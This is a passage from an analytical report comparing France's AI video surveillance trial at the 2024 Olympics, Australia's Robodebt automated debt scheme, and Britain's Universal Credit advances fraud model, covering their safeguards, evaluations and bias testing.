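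The law also ruled out other uses. Cities including Nice and Marseille had already bought similar systems, whose legality was in doubt. Once the law defined what was allowed, SNCF and RATP cancelled tests planned for 2024 under a European research project, because the software could follow a person by clothing or general shape.

The experiment's ban on facial recognition applied only to live video. Investigators can analyse recordings under separate rules. In December 2024 the data protection authority, CNIL, ordered the interior ministry to correct breaches in its use of BriefCam, software that analyses recordings. CNIL had learned that police had used the software's facial recognition function in an investigation.

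### What the evaluation committee found

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events and about 70 sites, with at most about 800 cameras. The committee judged the results separately for each type of detection.

| Detection | Recorded results | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false | Broadly satisfactory |
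| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Excessive crowd density | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct, 41 false; Paris police, Paralympics: 401 alerts, 42 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics: two alerts, none false | Uncertain, with too few cases |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics: 42 correct, 151 false; SNCF, Olympics: 102 correct, 168 false | Very uneven |
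| Weapons | Only Cannes tested this; many false alerts at first, fewer later | Uneven |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: seven alerts, three false | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after initial tests | Very unsatisfactory |

Even correct alerts were often useless. Of SNCF's 102 correct detections of abandoned objects, 81 were cleaning equipment. The software also mistook benches, puddles and seated people for luggage, and the committee was particularly concerned that it might single out homeless people. In Cannes, it mistook a pavement for a person who had fallen.

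The figures show how far an operator could trust an alert, but they give little indication of how often the software missed an incident. To count missed incidents, people would have had to watch the same video without the software's help, which operators rarely did. The committee had also wanted staff to stage incidents, for instance by leaving a bag on a platform, to see whether the software raised an alert.

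The software led to very few interventions. The committee credited it with one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, six of them for intrusions. In Cannes, officers went to check one suspected weapon, which turned out to be a blunt sword won at a funfair. RATP claims 62 interventions, but the committee describes these as alerts passed to the security control room, only some of which led staff to act on the ground. During the Olympics, RATP received 1,569 correct alerts and passed 14 to the control room.

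This was partly because thousands of extra police officers, soldiers and volunteers were already watching the Games sites, which made the software less useful at the event that had justified the law. It worked best at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where it covered a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols. The committee also had only about nine months to observe the system, and almost all the evidence concerned one supplier, Wintics.

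#### Whether users kept to the conditions

The Comité d'évaluation found no use of the software outside the permitted events or detections. Police considered using it to catch whoever was damaging fibre-optic cables during the Olympics, but the law might not have allowed it, so an officer reviewed the footage instead. RATP likewise decided against a staged crowd test in a closed station. The scope limits therefore constrained operators even when a wider use would have been convenient, and count as kept during the trial.

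Human confirmation also stayed in place, although the film festival in Cannes strained it badly. The software raised 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute, with one officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 and did not review the other 11,555. Nobody suffered an automatic penalty, since an unread alert has no effect, but a system that leaves so many alerts unread offers little protection to a person in danger. Cannes later raised the alert thresholds and chose its cameras more carefully, which made the workload more manageable.

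Disclosure was weaker. Operators put up the required posters, but many were so small that committee members who knew about the trial walked past without noticing them. Only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the experiment during the Olympics. The Paris police prefect signed the authorisation for the start of the Games on 25 July 2024, but his office published it five days late, which made it harder to challenge in court.

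The committee concluded that the system, as tested, did not infringe civil liberties, but warned that people could get used to surveillance. It declined to recommend whether to abandon the experiment, extend it or make it permanent, which it considered a political choice. It also thought the trial was too narrow to settle whether AI video surveillance is worthwhile in general.

### Support for wider use came before the report

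Several public statements in favour of keeping or extending the technology predate the evaluation:

- **June 2023:** The Senate adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public places. The committee cites it as an example of legislators proposing wider use before the experiment had begun.
- **25 September 2024:** Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police prefect, told the National Assembly's law committee that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it.
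- **2 October 2024:** A press report that the government planned to extend the system across the country appears in the OECD's *France to Generalize AI-Powered Surveillance Post-2024 Olympics*. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than Nuñez's testimony.
- **Late 2024:** The prime minister's office said that a report was due by the end of December, according to The Connexion's *Debate over whether to keep Olympic surveillance system in Paris*, and that a decision would follow it.
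- **January 2025:** The committee completed its report. The legal deadline had been 31 December, but members were still interviewing a civil liberties group on 10 January.

Nuñez had some basis for his opinion because his officers had used the system. But his force had chosen not to collect performance statistics during the Olympics, so when he spoke it had figures only from the Paralympics, which had just ended. The government still had to wait for Parliament, so the evaluation came before the decision, but the main user had already made up its mind. The evaluation commitment counts as weakened because the study, though serious, arrived late, after important participants in the debate had taken sides.

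### The failed attempt of 2025

*Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a Senate review from February 2025, found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, according to the Senate's summary. The senators saw several reasons to continue the trial, including unanimous support from its users and the committee's finding on civil liberties.

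Supporters tried to extend the experiment with an amendment to a transport security bill. The French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill, and on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council ruled that this one had none. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, cites the ruling in a brief on another law. The ruling was procedural and did not find the surveillance itself unconstitutional. The permission had expired more than three weeks earlier. The president signed the transport law on 28 April (Journal officiel, *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025*, 2025).

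### Article 35 of the 2030 Games bill

The government tried again with a bill on the 2030 Winter Games, which was more closely related to event security. Article 35 proposed to revive the trial until 31 December 2027. The bill also includes the date 30 September 2027, which seems to be the deadline for the next evaluation, again three months before expiry.

In December 2025 the National Assembly rejected several attempts to remove the article, including *Amendement N° 19* (Molac, Colombani and Mathiasin, 2025) and *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025). A joint committee of both houses then produced a common version (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*), and the Sénat appears to have adopted the final text in its 2025–26 session. These documents do not establish that the law was in force in late 2026. If it took effect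 with the dates the Assembly debated, the experiment is now in its second run and will lapse at the end of 2027.

Article 35 amends the 2023 law instead of replacing it, so the limits on events and detections, the ban on facial recognition and the rule on human confirmation still apply unless the new text changes them. The main changes are to the dates and possibly to who may use the system. In *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, a parliamentary question of September 2025, Lahmar objects that a Senate committee had opened access to local public employees. Previously, only police, gendarmes, firefighters and the transport operators' own security staff could use the system. Cannes had asked for this change because its camera operators are not police officers and could not handle alerts. If the change survived into the final law, it would let more trained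 people monitor the system, but would also weaken a limit that kept a policing task with the police.

### The arguments for and against renewal

Supporters have a reasonable case that the first trial was a poor test. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so software that points staff to the right screen could be valuable on an ordinary day, when there are fewer police than during the Olympics. The government's delegation for the Games argued that the 2030 venues would include vast, unfenced mountain areas, which resemble Vaires-sur-Marne more than central Paris. In the evaluation committee's survey of 1,005 people, 81 percent favoured AI cameras that spot risky situations without identifying anyone. But when asked about security priorities, 38 percent ranked having more officers on the street first, and only 18 percent chose AI video.

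Defenders of the original law also pointed to its safeguards, of which they counted 28, according to *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics* (Laanstra-Corn and Sewell, 2024).

Opponents answer that the evaluation does not justify continuing. Lahmar cites a parliamentary review that credited the massive human presence for the security of the 2024 Games. She also fears that people who know they are constantly watched will censor themselves. Molac and colleagues warned that renewal would normalize mass surveillance. Many opponents also expect facial recognition to follow. The trial provides no evidence of that, since operators respected the ban on facial recognition, but a later law could lift the ban.

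Others doubted that the trial was a real experiment. In the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 23 mars 2023* (2023), the left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis recalled that the government had extended police body cameras to general use after an evaluation of about ten pages. In a later Assemblée amendment, his party, La France insoumise, accused the government of preparing to put algorithmic surveillance into ordinary law, citing remarks to local officials by Nuñez, who was by then interior minister.

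### What the end date achieved

The end date counts as a safeguard that was kept. Because the permission lapsed by default, supporters needed a parliamentary majority and a lawful procedure to restore it, and their first attempt failed. The legal basis for live use at events had expired more than eight months before the Assembly debated article 35. Opponents had the evaluation available and could force votes on deleting the article. London's fixed-camera pilot had no published end date and gave nobody a comparable opportunity.

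The end date could not make legislators act on disappointing results. The trial was short, relied on one main supplier and took place under exceptional policing, so it produced too little information, which supports an extension under the Conseil d'État's test. But the same reasoning could justify a third trial if the second is inconclusive. If good results lead to permanent use and poor ones to more testing, the surveillance continues whatever the results. Legislators could avoid this by deciding beforehand what would count as failure, such as exceeding a maximum share of false alerts or falling short of a minimum number of useful interventions.

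The new date makes a third trial more likely, because it falls about two years before the Games the bill is meant to serve. *Amendement N° 69* (Regol, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) would have tied the software to the event by allowing it only from September 2029 to March 2030, but the Assemblée nationale rejected this too. One supporter told its law committee that in 2028 Parliament would have to pass a new law or give up the technology.

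Other legislators have proposed wider use before that choice is made. A bill in the Sénat would allow algorithmic video surveillance generally and could add detection of things such as broken glass and stray animals. Another, in the Assemblée nationale, would allow the technology in shops, and its rapporteur rewrote it to include the safeguards of the 2023 law. Neither fits the usual picture of function creep, because each needs an open vote. But under the shop bill, conditions that Parliament accepted for exceptional events would apply to surveillance for everyday theft.

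## Robodebt in Australia: from manual review to automated debt notices

Unlike the French camera trial, Australia's Robodebt scheme began without the change in law that a government department had said it would need. The scheme, named by the press, ran from 2015 to 2019. It aimed to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with those employers had reported to the tax office. The software followed fixed arithmetic rules and did not learn from data, but it took over work that compliance officers had done. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

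The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account. Most of the history below comes from the overview of its final report, as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

### Manual review before 2015

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law ties each fortnight's benefit to what they earned in that fortnight. Employers could give the tax office a single total for a period of up to a full financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, compared the two sets of figures. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, because the person might have earned the money in months when they received no benefit.

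Officers treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year they selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The department raised a debt only after these checks.

This left a large backlog. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes an internal email from November 2014. The department had mismatches for 260,000 people from a single year and enough staff to review about 30,000 of them. For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, it had 866,857 unexamined mismatches. At 20,000 a year, clearing them would have taken 43 years.

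The email proposed keeping the old method for the highest-risk cases and using a "streamlined" one for everyone else, so people with the weakest evidence against them would have had the least checking. The backlog was also worth less than its size suggested, because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so strongest files for each year and had probably recovered most of the money.

### How averaging creates a debt

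The streamlined method relied on income averaging, which officials also called smoothing. The software divided the total pay an employer reported evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. If the employer has reported only a yearly total, the calculation runs as follows:

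1. The employer reported A$26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.
2. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by half of A$900, or A$450.
3. The worker received the full A$600 in 13 fortnights, so the apparent overpayment is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.
4. A 10 percent "recovery fee" brings the demand to A$6,435.

The worker's real debt is zero. Averaging gives the right answer if somebody earns the same amount every fortnight and the employer's dates are accurate, but many people who move on and off benefits have irregular earnings. The department had some indication of the problem, because a planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13 percent. An overall figure can conceal debts that are entirely false, because other people's debts may hardly change.

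Officials later defended the method by noting that the department had averaged incomes since at least 1981 in cases where it lacked detailed information. But before Robodebt, officers had done this only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real income. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default for anyone who did not supply other evidence that the department accepted.

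### From the pilot to 20,000 notices a week

The pilot began in early 2015. The scheme then went through four named stages, which Services Australia lists in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The review totals in the table come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

| Stage | Who checked the figures | Who had to produce evidence | Scale or response |
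|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review, before 2015 | An officer, using the file, the person and the employer | Mainly the department, which could compel employers to answer | About 20,000 files a year |
| Pilot and PAYG Manual Intervention Process, from 2015 | Staff handled cases by hand, but relied on the tax figure if nobody replied | The recipient | About 40 percent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact |
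| Online Compliance Intervention, from July 2016 | Software, in most cases without an officer | The recipient, online | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016; 220,439 reviews |
| Employment Income Confirmation, from early 2017 | Software, with many temporary staff to handle enquiries | The recipient | 681,292 reviews |
| Check and Update Past Income, from October 2018 | Much the same | The recipient | 247,459 reviews |

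The last part of the online system's limited release covered about 1,000 people. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The department did not sustain this rate, and a notice is not a completed review. The three stages from 2016 onwards produced 1,149,190 reviews in a little over three years, or roughly 350,000 a year, which is still about 17 times the old annual number. Checking each file the old way would have taken about 17 times the staff.

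Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It also sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

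Replying to the first letter could still lead to a false debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the total they had earned. Many did so because the yearly total was correct, and nobody had warned them that the software would then spread it across fortnights, including those in which they had earned nothing.

### What the pilot had already revealed

Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, a clear warning to the department that the other 60 percent would get an averaged debt by default once the system was automatic. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people in the online scheme, or 76 percent, had averaged debts. The share was probably higher than 60 percent because some of those who replied had only confirmed the yearly total.

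The Royal Commission found that the department had not properly evaluated either the pilot or the manual process before the full rollout. The software still had serious faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and treated certain allowances wrongly. Nobody had tested the screens with the people who would use them, and the department had scheduled that test for 2017, after the rollout.

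Scott Britton, an official who worked on the scheme, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had been developed far too hastily. He had resisted pressure from a more senior official to launch the online system. While on leave in September 2016, he learned that the pilot had ended and the system was live with many faults unfixed. This is one participant's recollection from nine years later, but it fits what the Royal Commission found about the software.

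### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, had identified the central problem before the pilot began. On 7 November 2014, a policy adviser there wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, which assessed income fortnight by fortnight, and that the resulting debts could be wrong. The adviser could not see how the government would defend such debts in a tribunal. On 18 December, an in-house lawyer added that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

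In February 2015 a briefing to ministers said the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop it and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

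The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

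Openly asking for a new law would have exposed the plan to the kind of debate France held over its cameras. The Royal Commission noted that parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and that the change would certainly have met opposition.

### Savings targets and expansion

The 2015–16 budget package that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Officials estimated that 866,857 reviews would save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. The government had therefore committed to a number of reviews and the expected savings before the pilot could show how many mismatches were real overpayments.

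The target also left little room for human checking. According to the Royal Commission, moving nearly the whole process online was critical to the predicted savings. An officer who spent several hours on a file would have added to staff costs, and if payslips from the employer then showed no debt, there would have been nothing to recover.

The government extended the scheme twice before it had good evidence. The mid-year budget update of 2015 added two financial years of tax data, months before the online system's limited release. The 2016–17 update added another three, which the minister had agreed to on 6 October 2016, weeks after the full rollout. Officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in each year meant hundreds of thousands of debts.

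Savings fell short of the forecast. The department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

### Safeguards removed and safeguards never in place

The department dropped the main safeguards of manual review at the start of the pilot. Officers no longer had to investigate a discrepancy before asking the recipient to explain it, and the department no longer had to seek the employer's records before raising a debt. It also removed the limit on when officers could use averaging. A comparison of the pilot with the 2016 rollout would miss these changes, because the pilot's safeguards were already weaker than those in ordinary practice.

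The rollout then removed the staff who had handled cases by hand during the pilot, and with them most of the remaining human review. In contrast, Britain kept caseworker review for its benefit-advance fraud model after the trial.

Other protections were missing or inadequate from the start. The pilot had no sound legal basis and no proper evaluation. The department did not consult outside welfare organisations about how the scheme might affect people, and its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt. Scaling up exposed far more people to these failings.

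The department's strongest defence was that recipients could correct the figures. They had 21 days to respond, and the department used averaging only if they did not supply better information. This safeguard can protect people who receive the letter, understand it and still have their payslips, but it could not replace a check by an officer when most people in the pilot had not contacted the department.

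#### Why appeals and investigations did not stop it

Outside bodies could review the department's decisions throughout, but the department could comply one case at a time or withhold information from them. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging alone did not prove that the person owed anything. The department recalculated those debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

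Some tribunal members objected to averaging, but in a case over a debt of A$2,495, one member accepted it as reasonable when better information was unavailable. When the recipient appealed in November 2016, the department's lawyers advised waiving the whole debt, partly because defending it would cost more than it was worth and a hearing might lead to questions about averaging. Waiving the debt was a sensible way to settle one small claim, but it also avoided a ruling that could have protected thousands of other recipients.

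By then complaints were rising quickly, and over Christmas the press reported on families with demonstrably wrong debts, people who first heard of a debt from a collector, and a young man's suicide. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements. When the Ombudsman investigated, Social Services officials gave a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but accepted that the scheme followed the law. Ministers cited that report against critics for the next two years.

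Most of the reviews came after this point. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts 928,751 reviews from early 2017 onwards, or 81 percent of the total for the three later stages. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible, but the advice was never finalised or acted on.

Two Federal Court cases eventually forced the government to stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, but also agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly earnings. In November the government settled the second case, accepted a court declaration to the same effect, and ended the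 practice.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. According to Carney, repayments and cancelled debts totaled A$1.751 billion.

Recipients had also brought a class action, which the government agreed to settle in November 2020, on the day set for trial. It paid about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered information that the first settlement did not reflect, and the recipients' lawyers appealed in September 2024.

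A further settlement of A$548.5 million followed in September 2025 (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). It consists of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so compensation averages about A$3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

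The refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements total about A$2.4 billion, more than twice the A$1.1 billion that the first 866,857 reviews were supposed to save. Much of the A$2.4 billion is money the government should never have claimed, so it isn't all a loss to the budget, but it shows how inaccurate the savings estimate was.

### Reforms, and the missing law on automated decisions

The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Several concern how Robodebt got through Cabinet. According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), the government has implemented a rule that new proposals must state whether they need a change in the law to be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are also now in place.

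Two recommendations deal specifically with automated decisions:

- **Recommendation 17.1** asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain on their websites how automated decisions work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms.
- **Recommendation 17.2** asks it to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and ease of use.

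Neither the framework nor the dedicated audit power was in force in late 2026. The government's 2024 update described both recommendations as "ongoing". In July 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The word "consider" in the recommendations makes slow progress easier to defend, because a government can consider a law for years without passing it.

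Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would implement both recommendations. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting on a framework that would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". This aim is reasonable because rules for all federal agencies would cover very different kinds of decision, but the Royal Commission had reported more than three years earlier.

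Carney judges that the reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge automated decisions, but do much less to prevent system-wide harm. Meanwhile, agencies continue to automate. In October 2026 the government announced that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties, more than two years after it began suspending them over IT errors and failures to apply social security policy. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that officials promised IT changes and better training, and that welfare advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

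## The Universal Credit advances model in Britain: human review and fairness checks after the trial

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP began using the model as a trial in 2021–22 and still runs it. Staff still decide every case the model flags, a step that Robodebt had removed in most cases. DWP also still tests the model for bias, but it did not publish a full set of test results until July 2025.

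An advance is a loan to a claimant who cannot wait for the first payment, and can be as large as that payment. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Fast loans attract fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the 18 months after DWP opened online applications. They were worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

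### How the model works

DWP outlines the process in a government transparency record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*:

1. **Training:** Developers give the software details of past requests together with their outcomes, and it learns which combinations of details went with fraud.
2. **Scoring:** When someone asks for an advance, the model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent.
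3. **Sorting:** Requests that score above a threshold, which DWP has not published, count as high risk.
4. **Review:** DWP holds the payment while a caseworker looks at the evidence and approves or declines the request. Low-risk requests go straight to payment unless another fraud control picks them out.

If DWP turns down an applicant for an advance, they can apply again, and their Universal Credit claim continues separately. They can also appeal in the usual way, but there is no special route for challenging the model.

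### What DWP promised

DWP disclosed little about the trial while it was under way. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister declined to publish the results or explain how the algorithms worked, because fraudsters could use the information. The minister said DWP had carried out an equalities assessment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* adds two assurances from an NAO report, that a caseworker would review every flagged claim and that DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week.

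The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, DWP then promised to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 annual report. DWP also admitted that the pilot algorithm "did not work very well at first" and had needed testing on a small group before the wider rollout. It promised to test new models on a small group first as well.

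That admission counts in favour of the trial, because a good reason to run a trial is to find faults while few people are exposed to them. But DWP kept the results secret, so nobody outside the department could check how badly the first version performed or which claimants it affected.

### What caseworkers see, and how often they disagree with the model

DWP has kept human review and taken sensible precautions against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Caseworkers do not see the risk score, and DWP does not tell them that the model made the referral. It also sends them some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low risk.

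The results suggest that caseworkers exercise judgement. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the fairness assessment published that July, compares the model's referrals with a random sample of requests. Caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often among the referrals. If they had refused every request they reviewed, the two rates would have been about the same.

DWP describes the random sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This probably means that DWP samples the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative of requests in general. It cannot mean that the sample is half high-risk and half low-risk requests, because the ratio could not then exceed 2.

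DWP has not published how often caseworkers approve requests that the model flags, and it withholds the number of referrals. Caseworkers probably approve most flagged requests, judging by a rough calculation from DWP's other figures. For them to refuse more than half of the model's referrals, at least 17 percent of all requests would have to be fraudulent (50 ÷ 2.9). DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between zero and £60 million, or at most 7.5 percent of the money paid. That estimate excludes fraud that DWP's controls stopped, so it does not directly measure fraudulent requests, but even its upper end is less than half of 17 percent.

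DWP typically paid advances on the day of the request if no fraud control had intervened, and the next day if the model had flagged the request and a caseworker then approved it. Other fraud controls caused the same median delay. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes genuine applicants whom caseworkers wrongly refused. Even a one-day delay can matter to someone who needs the advance to buy food.

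Human review therefore counts as a safeguard that was kept. But without the numbers of referrals and reviewers, outsiders cannot work out how much time a caseworker has for each decision.

### Bias tests that DWP kept mostly private

DWP continued to test the model, but for years it resisted showing anyone the results. MPs asked to see its latest fairness assessment, "in confidence if necessary", as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reports. The results then came out in stages:

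- **February 2024:** An internal analysis found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person made each decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* explains that DWP had blacked out which age groups and nationalities were affected.
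- **December 2024:** An MP asked for the equality impact assessment that DWP had carried out before introducing the model. The minister, Andrew Western, refused because publication would make the model less effective against fraud, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).
- **July 2025:** DWP published a fairness assessment with figures for each group, covering April 2024 to March 2025.

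Western had pointed the MP to a page of the 2023–24 annual report, where DWP had promised to publish its analyses. The full figures appeared more than 15 months after that financial year ended, and they covered 2024–25. The commitment to publish counts as weakened because, although DWP eventually met much of it, for about three years MPs and claimants could not use the results to argue for changes to a model already in use.

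The July 2025 assessment also weakens DWP's earlier argument for secrecy, because it contains the kind of age and nationality comparisons that the department blacked out the year before.

### Who is referred, and who is then refused

DWP's assessment uses two measures. "Risking disparity" compares how often the model flags requests from different groups. "Outcome disparity" compares how often caseworkers refuse the requests it has flagged. Both divide a group's rate by the rate for the largest group, so 1 means no difference, and DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

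An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge. Each group makes 10,000 requests.

| Group | Flagged | Refused | Approved after a delay | Share of flagged requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| B | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The model's referrals are equally accurate for groups A and B, but it flags group B twice as often and therefore delays twice as many people in that group whose requests turn out to be acceptable. It is also less accurate for group C, where it leads to no more refusals than in group A but delays more than twice as many people.

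DWP's actual results for 2024–25 include examples of both patterns:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
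| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Non-UK nationals resemble group B. The model flagged their requests more than twice as often as those from UK nationals, and caseworkers refused about the same share of each group's flagged requests. The model was therefore about equally accurate for both groups, but non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have an acceptable request held up.

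As with group C, the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 far more often and was right about them less often. The figure for people aged 66 and over is the most striking but the least reliable. Few people that age can claim Universal Credit, and they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios point the same way. They did not for people aged 45 and over, and DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". The department promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

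This test can miss a problem, as the figures for couples show. Both of their ratios are below 1, so DWP counted the result as consistent. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, and caseworkers refused those requests only about a quarter as often. The model was much less accurate for couples, yet under the test this was not a reason to retrain it. Differences in accuracy deserve the kind of investigation that DWP decided on for older claimants, though they do not prove unfair treatment, because they can arise even when the same threshold applies to everyone.

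Both the model and the test of its fairness depend on caseworkers' decisions. DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, so a mistaken refusal makes the model look more accurate. The model also learns from past outcomes. If caseworkers were too suspicious of a particular group, the model could learn to flag that group, and further refusals would appear to confirm those flags. The random sample helps DWP find fraud that the model misses, but it does not reveal caseworkers' mistakes.

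Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the people whom the model flagged had answered the department's optional questions about race, sex and other characteristics. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Telling caseworkers to treat everyone alike does not make up for the missing tests, because the model has already determined whose payments are held.

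The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, saw classified information and was satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. It took no further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). This is useful independent evidence, but it does not explain the difference in referrals. A model that does not use nationality can still flag non-UK nationals more often if other details of their claims resemble those in past fraud cases.

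#### After the promise to retrain

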